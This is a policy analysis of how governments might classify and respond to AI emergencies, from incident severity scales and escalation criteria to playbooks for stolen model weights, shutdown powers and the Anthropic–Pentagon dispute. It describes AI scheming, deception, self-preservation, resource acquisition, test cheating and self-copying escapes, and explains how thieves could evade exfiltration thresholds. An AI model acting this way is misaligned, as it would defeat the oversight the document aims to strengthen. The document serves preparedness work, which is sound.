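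Averaging scores makes the ranking more consistent, but it can hide the score that matters most. Suppose an analyst scores a theft of model weights at 100 for potential impact and 10 on five other measures. If all six measures count equally, the average is 25. An office network failure that scores 40 on every measure would rank higher. CISA weights its measures differently, but any average has this weakness to some degree.

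Even the numbers can cause confusion. Britain, like the United States, has six levels, but NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* makes category 1 the national emergency, whereas level 1 on the American scale is "low". The American plan also needs a conversion between its cyber scale and a disaster scale on which 1 is the worst. Allies handling an incident together would do better to use the levels' names instead of their numbers.

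The two columns of the table also measure different things. An American cyber level describes one incident, while the loss-of-control level mostly describes how far the problem has spread across AI systems in general, much like the terrorism threat levels it is partly modeled on. A minister can use the loss-of-control level to decide when to pay for better monitoring, but it is much less useful to an officer dealing with one escaped agent.

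Its seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals that succeeded in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report evidence that all seven have already occurred in some form, though much of it comes from experiments designed to provoke them. They don't say which level applies now, which is hard to judge partly because the levels overlap. If several laboratories find the same sign and nobody has seen it in real use, the evidence fits both level 1 and level 2. The agents that filed visa applications are also hard to place, because Anthropic was testing them but they reached a live government website. It also isn't clear whether one item on the level 4 list is enough to reach that level, in which case any measurable harm would turn the scale red.

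The scheme also includes a threshold past which nobody can make a system safe again without destructive measures. That would be a more useful dividing line for a government, because crossing it changes what officials can do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and at high levels there may be too little time to contain them.

### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

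*The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts individual loss-of-control events into three categories by outcome. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

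The researchers began with 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They set the line between the deviation and bounded categories at $1.4 billion in damage. They based this on a 2011 Department of Homeland Security assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation.

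The categories are meant to depend on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but the researchers used the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore doesn't separate a violent event that ends in an hour from a milder one that nobody can stop, although a government would handle them very differently.

The choice of threshold also matters. The 2011 assessment set the threshold at $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system caused $500 million of damage to a power grid, it would count as a national event under the department's rule for an attack but as a deviation under the Apollo line. Existential catastrophe is at around $550 trillion on the graph, so the bounded category covers a nearly 400,000-fold range of damage, which is too wide for any single response to suit.

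Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact and are meant to help people discuss the subject. The categories do help, for instance by showing why two respected definitions of "loss of control" conflict. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could describe a model that cheats on a test. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, so the cheating model wouldn't count. An official who announces a "loss of control" without saying which definition is meant may frighten people over a deviation, and they may then ignore the next warning.

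### China's emergency grades

Chinese officials have added AI to an emergency system they already use for natural disasters, accidents and disease. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for mass monitoring and prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards.

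In September 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten types, taken from an existing national standard, and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and tampering with models.

Recording type and severity separately, rather than on a single scale, helps because the type can indicate which specialists to call and the severity can indicate how large an effort to make. An officer can also record whichever one they are sure of first. But ten types at four levels make 40 combinations, far too many for separate plans, so most would have to share responses.

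Zhang and colleagues think that China's current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safety measures for each threshold a model might cross. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed a version in which "yellow lines" give early warning and "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. Such thresholds sort models before anything goes wrong, which can save time later. If someone steals a model, the officer can look up whether it is dangerous.

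### Criteria for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues come closest to a procedure that a duty officer could follow. In their flowchart, assessors work through eight criteria to decide whether to escalate an incident to other countries, send an alert, or discard it. A discarded incident may still leave work for the developer or the national government.

1. Was AI a cause? If assessors are reasonably confident that it wasn't, they discard the case. If they are unsure, they keep it provisionally and look for more evidence.
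2. Is the system in scope? The proposal excludes no field, including defence.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? Assessors escalate at once if an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or if a developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
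4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Assessors combine incidents that share a root cause. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm in any one category reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, they escalate. The categories range from physical injury to privacy and democratic norms.
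6. Has harm occurred in at least two countries? If so, they escalate. They also escalate if harm is still spreading across borders and either containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Other cross-border spread gets an alert.
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others, even though it has stopped spreading? If so, they escalate.
8. Did a near miss almost cause level 4 or 5 harm, through a failure that could affect other developers or countries? If so, they send an alert.

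The immediate triggers resemble the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, no matter how few people are ill. They also correct a serious weakness in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, which treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer may know that its weights were stolen but never learn whether anyone was hurt as a result.

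The wording about confirmation is particularly good because an officer doesn't have to prove that a developer has lost control, only that the developer can't show it still has control. A government could use much of the flowchart internally by replacing Gomez and colleagues' questions about other countries with questions about other departments.

The researchers tested the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two led to alerts and three were discarded, including the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, potentially the most severe case in the set. They attribute that discard to a military exclusion, although they state in their second criterion that there isn't one. Perhaps they tested an earlier draft. They suggest that such cases might need a route to another authority,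 which a national security plan would have to provide.

### Disputed thresholds

The tests also show how easily people can disagree about a threshold. In January 2026 users of Grok, xAI's model, generated sexualised images of women and children without consent, peaking at about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues report in one passage that the combined harm crossed their severity threshold, but in another that it reached only level 3 in several categories and that the case escalated because it crossed borders. Officials from rival departments with an hour to decide will also reach conflicting verdicts, since a single team did so with months to think.

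One cause is that the scale measures deaths and money better than distress or loss of dignity. It also rates each kind of harm separately, so several level 3 harms never add up to a level 4. An average has the opposite weakness, because many low scores can hide a high one. A better rule would escalate a case if any one score is very high or several are moderately high.

Numerical thresholds help when officials can measure the quantities early. Under the EU's rules for financial firms, an incident affecting a critical service is major if it passes thresholds such as affecting 10 per cent of users, affecting 100,000 clients or lasting 24 hours. An engineer can check these without a lawyer. For harms that can't be counted, planners can attach two or three worked examples to each level, including one that falls just short of it.

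Someone also has to make the final decision on an event's category. In Britain, only the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and law enforcement have the authority to categorise a cyber incident. For an AI plan, it would make sense to let one named office set the category and any department object in writing, while the first steps of the response go ahead. If the dispute is about whether to act, changing the category won't settle it, and the event should be escalated as a hard case.

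### Unknown causes and false alarms

When hospital computers fail, officials may not know for hours whether the cause is an attacker, a company's runaway AI agent or a bad software update. They can still give the event a provisional category based on what they can see. They should record how confident they are, when they will review the category and what evidence would change it. Gomez and colleagues rate confidence about AI's role as high, medium or low, and keep doubtful cases open while someone investigates. They didn't always do this in their own test, where they discarded an alleged ricin plot in India although nobody had established whether AI was involved.

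A case that might cause irreversible harm would start at the higher level and move to a lower one later. This approach draws on an argument from environmental economics by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), that when a choice can't be undone and its consequences are still uncertain, there is value in keeping other options open until more is known. For example, treating a theft of model weights as minor on the first night may forfeit the only chance to stop it.

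But the same argument can favour waiting, because some government responses are also irreversible. A missile strike is at least as hard to undo as the theft of a file. A provisional high level should therefore trigger reversible steps, such as waking experts, preserving records and isolating a few machines, while permanent steps should require better evidence.

Suppose a response costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *L* if the emergency is real. On average, responding is worthwhile if the probability that the emergency is real is greater than *C/L*. If disconnecting a data centre for a night costs $10 million and could prevent a $2 billion loss, a probability above 0.5 per cent is enough. If the only way to prevent the same loss is a national shutdown costing $1 billion, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent.

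At 0.5 per cent, a government would be accepting 199 false alarms for every real emergency. The calculation may justify this, but companies would start to delay reports and officers would stop hurrying. Gomez and colleagues warn that escalating on weak evidence can reduce confidence in the whole process. An adversary could also set off alarms deliberately to make a government disconnect its own services. Planners should count the false alarms for each trigger, and either tighten the triggers that rarely lead to a real problem or make their first steps less burdensome.

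It is also sensible to set a fixed time for reviewing a provisional level, when a named official must either confirm it or write down the new fact that justifies lowering it. If the level lapsed automatically, a busy team may drop a real emergency by accident, but if it never lapsed, every case given a high level would stay at a high level.

### Staying just below the line

Counting over a longer period makes it harder for an adversary to succeed by staying just below a known threshold. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when 5 per cent of a model's weights leave a data centre in one day. A thief who takes 4 per cent a day has the whole model in 25 days. If the 5 per cent limit instead applies to the total over the past 30 days, the theft takes about 600 days, by which time the model may not be worth stealing.

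Combining related incidents, as in the fourth criterion, works the same way. But an adversary who knows the fixed time window can wait it out, and one who uses a different method each time may leave no shared cause to find. The EU's financial rules use a six-month window, which is harder to wait out but brings in more unrelated events. Governments could say publicly that they combine incidents but keep the exact windows secret.

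They also need a central body that receives reports from every developer. A single developer can usually recognise repeated faults in its own systems, but only a body with everyone's reports could notice the same group probing five developers a little at a time. Even those reports may not be enough. Gomez and colleagues found that the evidence linking a set of Russian influence operations came from intelligence agencies and journalists, and that data from AI companies alone would not have revealed the pattern.

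Some harms are always present at a low level, which makes a fixed threshold hard to use. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that level triggers escalation, officials will be escalating constantly, but if they treat it as normal, they may miss it getting worse. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a baseline and escalating when there is an unusual rise, as banks do with fraud. That requires shared definitions and continuous data, which developers don't yet provide. An adversary who increases the harm slowly enough can also raise the baseline, so officials should compare each month with a fixed earlier period as well as with the month before.

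Whatever thresholds planners set, some people who study them will learn how to avoid detection. Planners can therefore let an experienced officer use judgement to raise an event by one level when it doesn't meet the written test, provided the officer gives a reason and someone reviews the decision the next day.

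## Deciding the response to each category

Once officials have settled on a category, they write a playbook entry that tells the people on duty what to do when an event fits it. The entry should be short, because the duty officer may not have looked at it for months and will have to read it during the event.

### What an entry contains

A complete entry covers the trigger, the lead agency, the first actions, the legal authority for them, the people to notify, the limits on the actions, how long they may last, and when to pass the case to someone more senior. If planners leave one of these out, somebody will have to settle it during the emergency.

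One category is model weights leaving a data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy it in about 27 minutes, so an entry that begins with a conference call would be too slow. The American entry below is invented, including the agreement with the operator.

| Item | Entry for a suspected theft of model weights |
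|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 1 per cent of a listed model's weights have gone to an unapproved address within 30 days, and the operator has not confirmed that the transfer has stopped. (A listed model is one that showed dangerous capabilities in tests.) |
| Lead agency | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, directs containment. The FBI investigates the theft. |
| First actions | The operator's software cuts the affected servers' outside connections for 15 minutes. The operator calls CISA's duty officer on a line they have already tested. It then keeps the servers disconnected for four hours, unless CISA's on-call director tells it to reconnect them. It saves its logs and replaces every password and key that could reach the weights. |
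| Legal authority | The operator's written consent, which it gave before hosting the model. The FBI gets a warrant for anything it takes from someone else's servers. |
| People to notify | Within 15 minutes, the FBI and the National Security Council's duty officer. Within an hour, the developer's chief executive, the National Security Agency and customers who have lost service. |
| Limits | Affected servers only. Nobody deletes data or enters a foreign network. Connections that hospitals and emergency services depend on stay open unless the weights are leaving through them. |
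| Time limit | Four hours. CISA's director may extend this once, to 24 hours, with a written reason. The operator then reconnects the servers unless a department head approves a longer cut-off. |
| Pass upward if | The copy has reached a foreign government, the operator refuses to cooperate, disconnection would endanger lives, CISA and the FBI disagree, or anyone proposes action against a foreign server. |

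The entry needs limits because an officer who is authorized to isolate servers and worried about missing one will probably isolate too many. The time limit means that anyone who wants to extend the disconnection has to justify it. The conditions for passing the case upward are mostly facts that an officer can check. A condition such as "if the situation is serious" would not work, because everyone involved will think it is. This entry covers only theft over a network, so the theft of a physical disk drive would need a separate one.

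### Automatic, default and menu responses

In this entry, the 15-minute cut is automatic, so nobody has to approve it. The four-hour extension is a default that goes ahead unless a named official stops it. For anything more drastic, such as disabling a foreign server that holds the stolen copy, officials would need a menu of prepared options, and nothing would happen until someone chose one.

Automatic responses work best when they do little harm and are easy to reverse. American stock exchanges, for example, automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close early enough in the day. Nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified, and a mistaken halt does little harm because trading soon resumes.

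Keeping the automatic step short also makes false alarms less expensive. Suppose again that disconnecting a data centre for a night costs $10 million and could prevent a $2 billion loss. If the night lasts ten hours, a 15-minute cut costs about $250,000. That cut is worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above roughly 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 200 for the whole night. This assumes that the servers restart cleanly and that somebody uses the 15 minutes to check the alarm. Someone may set off false alarms deliberately, so a person should take over after two or three automatic cuts in a day.

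A default, where the action goes ahead unless an official objects in time, is better for actions that are disruptive but reversible, such as taking a widely used model offline for a day. The action then doesn't depend on reaching the official, but it also goes ahead if the on-call director is asleep or the attack has disabled the phones. Planners should therefore use a default only where acting by mistake would do less harm than mistakenly waiting, and otherwise treat silence as a refusal.

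Officials may also use their veto too rarely. They can blame the plan if they let it run and it goes badly, but they will have to answer for whatever follows if they stop it. Asking them to record a yes or no, with a reason, at least means that someone has considered whether to stop the plan.

Irreversible actions belong on a menu of options for the leader or the leader's delegate. For each option, planners can draft the order and the legal opinion, and describe the side effects. They should also estimate how long the option takes to carry out and when it will stop working. If freezing a stolen copy takes two hours to arrange, and the thief is likely to move it within three, the leader has one hour to decide.

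Whoever writes the menu of responses strongly influences the choice. Curlee's complaint about options papers that offer no diplomatic solution would also apply to a menu written only by the Pentagon. The menu should include doing nothing and list the disadvantages of that choice.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which a menu of responses would have been hard to write in advance. In four runs, players acted as the Principals Committee and recommended an American response to AI that had taken control of robots, drones and the systems behind water and power supplies. Neither option for those systems would be a safe default, because switching them off could leave cities without water and leaving them on would keep the AI in control of the supply.

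An action can also move from one group to another over time. Most users can manage without a model for an hour, but after a week without it, a hospital that relies on it may have cancelled treatment that patients can't get later. A response that starts as a default should therefore go to a senior official for a decision after a fixed period, as in the invented entry.

### Who leads the response

The United States already divides the work of responding to cyber incidents. Its National Cyber Incident Response Plan has four lines of effort, which SiliconANGLE's *CISA releases draft updates to National Cyber Incident Response for public comment* (2024) lists as asset response, threat response, intelligence support and affected entity response. The 2016 presidential directive on which the plan rests assigns the roles as follows.

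- **Asset response.** The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect and restore their systems and looks for others at risk.
- **Threat response.** The Justice Department, through the FBI, investigates, collects evidence and pursues the attackers.
- **Intelligence support.** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the agencies know about the threat.
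- **Affected entity response.** The victim deals with the effects on its own operations, customers and legal duties. If it is a private company, the government usually leaves this to the company.

In a significant incident, the lead agencies form a Unified Coordination Group. Each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment unless they agree otherwise, so the group can coordinate a response but can't overrule a member.

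This division of work would need an addition for AI. If a company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, CISA can help the hospital and the FBI can look for a culprit, but the most urgent task may be to get the developer to stop its agent. The developer is not the victim and may not be a suspect, so an AI plan could make dealing with the developer a fifth line and give it to an agency whose staff understand the model. Such staff may be hard to find. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is "playing catch-up".

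Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors go further and argue that governments shouldn't handle AI crises under cyber plans at all. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, they note that Australia defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system that coaches someone through making a biological weapon harms none of these. Officials who used the cyber plan would call the wrong people and follow the wrong steps.

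The weapon example is convincing, but the example of a model that escapes its operator and copies itself is less so. A model that copies itself onto other people's servers has compromised them, and a cyber team would know how to isolate those servers. The cyber plan probably works for escaped models once someone has added the developer to it, but help with weapons needs a separate entry under officials who know biology or chemistry.

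The American plan is also getting old. In December 2024, CISA published a draft revision, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), marked "pre-decisional". It later extended the comment deadline to 14 February 2025 (CISA, 2024). According to CISA's *New and Noteworthy An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a planning team from 60 organisations was then to discuss the final changes before the draft went for federal approval. CISA does not appear to have issued a final version since, so the 2016 plan is probably still the approved one. Anyone who copies agency roles from the draft into an AI playbook should check them with the agencies first.

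### Proposals for AI emergencies

Published proposals for AI emergencies differ most over how far a government should be able to compel companies.

In their July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. Their recommendations leave much of the work to developers, who would write and rehearse their own escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria for these incidents, track computing resources, and consider making incident reports compulsory.

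One practical reason to rely on developers is that they know how to shut down their own models. But the researchers also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A model that has left its developer's servers therefore needs its own entry, with different first actions.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a larger role for the government. The proposal has three phases, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

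1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose a national security risk. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument.
2. The developer reports an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. If appropriate, a government agency coordinates emergency containment.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and its documentation. It can then require every relevant developer, including those that had no incident, to fix the same weakness.

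For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person without cybersecurity training to find and exploit flaws in software. If such a person uses the model to do that, the claim has failed and the developer must report it, even if nobody was harmed. This gives officials a trigger that the developer defined before it had a reason to play down the event.

The definition may be too broad, since a small doubt about one supporting claim would count as an incident. It may also miss events that the developer never considered, because they don't weaken any claim. Ortega focuses on publicly released models, but notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. They would need to, because the agents that filed incomplete visa applications in 2026 were still in testing. A playbook would also have to define when containment is "appropriate" before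 an agency could contain anything under the second phase.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for the government to have powers over AI companies during an emergency. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Gevao, summarises the centre's plan, whose four objectives are anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Ministers would be able to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. The centre says that the government currently lacks the powers it would need and relies on voluntary commitments that are "imperfect and fragile".

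Grundy and Sadler come closest to listing first actions. A government might restrict access to a model, change its settings, pause a service or return it to an earlier version, isolate affected systems, or work with the companies that supply computing power. They want officials to agree beforehand on who can authorise each action and how it would affect essential services, but they don't assign the decisions to anyone. Pausing a service and returning it to an earlier version may need separate rules, because users lose the service during a pause but can keep working after a return if the earlier version is safe.

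Australia also depends on models and data centres in other countries. An Australian minister may be able to block Australians from using an American model, but probably can't stop it from running in the United States. The most useful first action may then be to call a particular official in Washington, which is why Grundy and Sadler want the plan to include direct lines of communication.

### Powers to stop an AI system

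In many emergencies, a developer will stop its model if the government asks. Legal powers matter if the developer refuses, perhaps because it thinks the alarm is false or its customers would lose millions. The United States has several powers that might help, but none clearly lets officials order a private company to stop a malfunctioning model.

| American power | Possible use | Main difficulty |
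|---|---|---|
| CISA's emergency directives | Make civilian federal agencies disconnect a system | They don't bind private companies |
| Search and seizure warrants | Take servers, or remove malicious code from private computers | A judge needs evidence of a crime, and a model can malfunction without one |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest | The threat has to come largely from abroad |
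| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Close facilities for wire communication | The president must first proclaim a war or threat of war, and it is unclear whether a data centre counts |

Warrants have worked on a large scale. In April 2021, the FBI used one to remove hackers' access tools from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email server software, without asking the owners first. The FBI could try to remove malicious AI agents from private machines the same way. But in 2021 it acted more than a month after Microsoft disclosed the flaw the hackers used, and a self-copying agent would probably have spread much further in that time.

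The Defense Production Act, another law people often suggest, was written to make companies produce things, which is nearly the opposite of making them stop. A president also cannot safely rely on the general powers of the office. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

The European Union has a more direct power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. This power would suit a model whose danger becomes clear over several weeks. It is less useful in the first hour, and withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop it running elsewhere.

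British ministers may have slightly more power than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption to health services or communications. They might be able to order a shutdown this way, but no government has used these powers. Lawyers would also have to draft the regulations during the crisis unless they had already done so.

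In June 2026, MPs debated a more specific power. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains New Clause 12, which would let the technology secretary or another secretary of state receive "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in them. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If officials closed premises or switched off systems to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

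These safeguards could go almost unchanged into a playbook entry. The definition of an emergency is less satisfactory. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this poses a catastrophic risk. The system must also be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Read literally, this definition leaves out an unreleased model that escapes during a test, and a spy who steals a model's weights without using AI.

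The clause came from the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI, whose *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that more than ten MPs from different parties supported it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, which suggests that the Commons did not adopt the clause. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called these powers a "vital safety net". Another part of the same bill would let ministers direct regulated bodies for national security purposes. That might cover some data centres without a special AI power, but not necessarily the company that developed the model.

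A shutdown power also creates risks, because a government could use it against a company it dislikes, and an attacker who got hold of the secure line could use it against the country. Those dangers are a reason for narrow definitions, court review, codes that officials verify, and rules about who may give the order. The question should still be settled before an emergency, because a frightened government would be more likely to claim broad powers during one.

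Planners can't fill a gap in the law by writing a better playbook. Britain's War Book set out the steps each department would take when a war began. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, argues that officials could not have designed or carried out the 1939 edition without existing emergency powers and a continuous series of War Books going back to 1911. Chatham House suggests that countries could draft emergency arrangements for AI now and postpone difficult questions, such as enforcement, until they approve the arrangements. That may work for a treaty, but a national playbook has to settle enforcement in advance because the duty officer needs to know whether the company has to obey. Until legislators provide a clear power to compel the company, its advance consent is the safest basis for acting in the first few hours.

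### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has assigned the review of American preparations to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton. President Trump announced it in early October 2026 and gave it 120 days to report, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force will work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department and other agencies on recommendations for responding to emerging threats. It will consider risks to sectors including finance, energy, transport and emergency services.

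The force's charter may keep it from addressing the largest legal gap. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Such a review could produce better procedures and a clearer division of work, but not a new power to stop a model. The charter does raise the possibility of legally requiring AI companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* adds that officials see industry as the main manager of AI risks, and that the force's work could continue past 120 days or move to a government agency.

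Two House Democrats have criticised the plan. Lori Trahan said that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. Gottheimer's doubt is hard to judge before the report appears. Trahan's criticism is stronger, partly because Clayton's own comparisons support it. He has compared AI governance to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, but both can act quickly because Congress has given them powers by law. The commission, for instance, can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days.

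A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would instead require defence officials to "develop preparedness plans detailing governmental response strategies" for AI scenarios. If it became law, this requirement would outlast the task force, but a Pentagon office may be badly placed to plan for a civilian company's malfunctioning model.

The force has organised quickly. RedState, a conservative outlet, reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the force adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's science advisers to study how AI affects cyber defence and essential services, how people might misuse it in biology and other dual-use fields, and how to keep models under control and hold someone accountable for them. On 5 November, the Justice Department launched its own task force to work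 with Clayton's. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud. The task force could help with stolen model weights or criminal misuse, but it is still unclear which agency would take charge if a law-abiding company lost control of its own model.

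## Agreeing permitted uses with AI suppliers

Governments will carry out many of their planned responses with AI models that private companies own. If an officer expects to use one to sort thousands of intrusion alerts, someone has to make sure beforehand that the model will do it, because the supplier's terms may forbid the use, the model may refuse the request, or the service may stop.

Contract terms can delay officials even if the supplier cannot enforce them, because a careful officer will ask a lawyer before breaking them. Refusals by the model are harder to foresee, because developers train models to turn down some requests and officials may not find out which ones until they make them. In 2025, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, found that it refused some of their prompts. Anthropic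 worked with them to fix the problem, but there might not be time to do that during an outbreak.

Service can also stop because of events that no contract can prevent. Iranian drone strikes in 2026 knocked out power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Officials may not know how much they depend on one supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recalling when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become.

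### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her ruling on the later dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

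In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, AI can combine someone's location records, browsing history and social contacts into a detailed picture of their life, even when each record reveals little by itself. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

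The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons, but that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who would decide doubtful cases than about any planned operation.

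Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

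At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The United States began its strikes on Iran the following day.

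Some agencies cut off Claude at once. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On 2 March, after announcing that it would disable Claude, the health department told staff to find out which work depended on it and what could replace it. The government caused the most abrupt loss of service in the dispute, so officials should plan for losing a model through their own leader's decision as well as the supplier's.

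The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, under two different laws. In a four-page memorandum for the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. On 4 March, he nevertheless emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August, after an earlier temporary injunction, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that the company didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk (10 U.S.C. § 3252), which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

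Her most useful finding for planners is that Anthropic can't shut down a Claude model after delivering it and the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it for use. From then on, Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change the model. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

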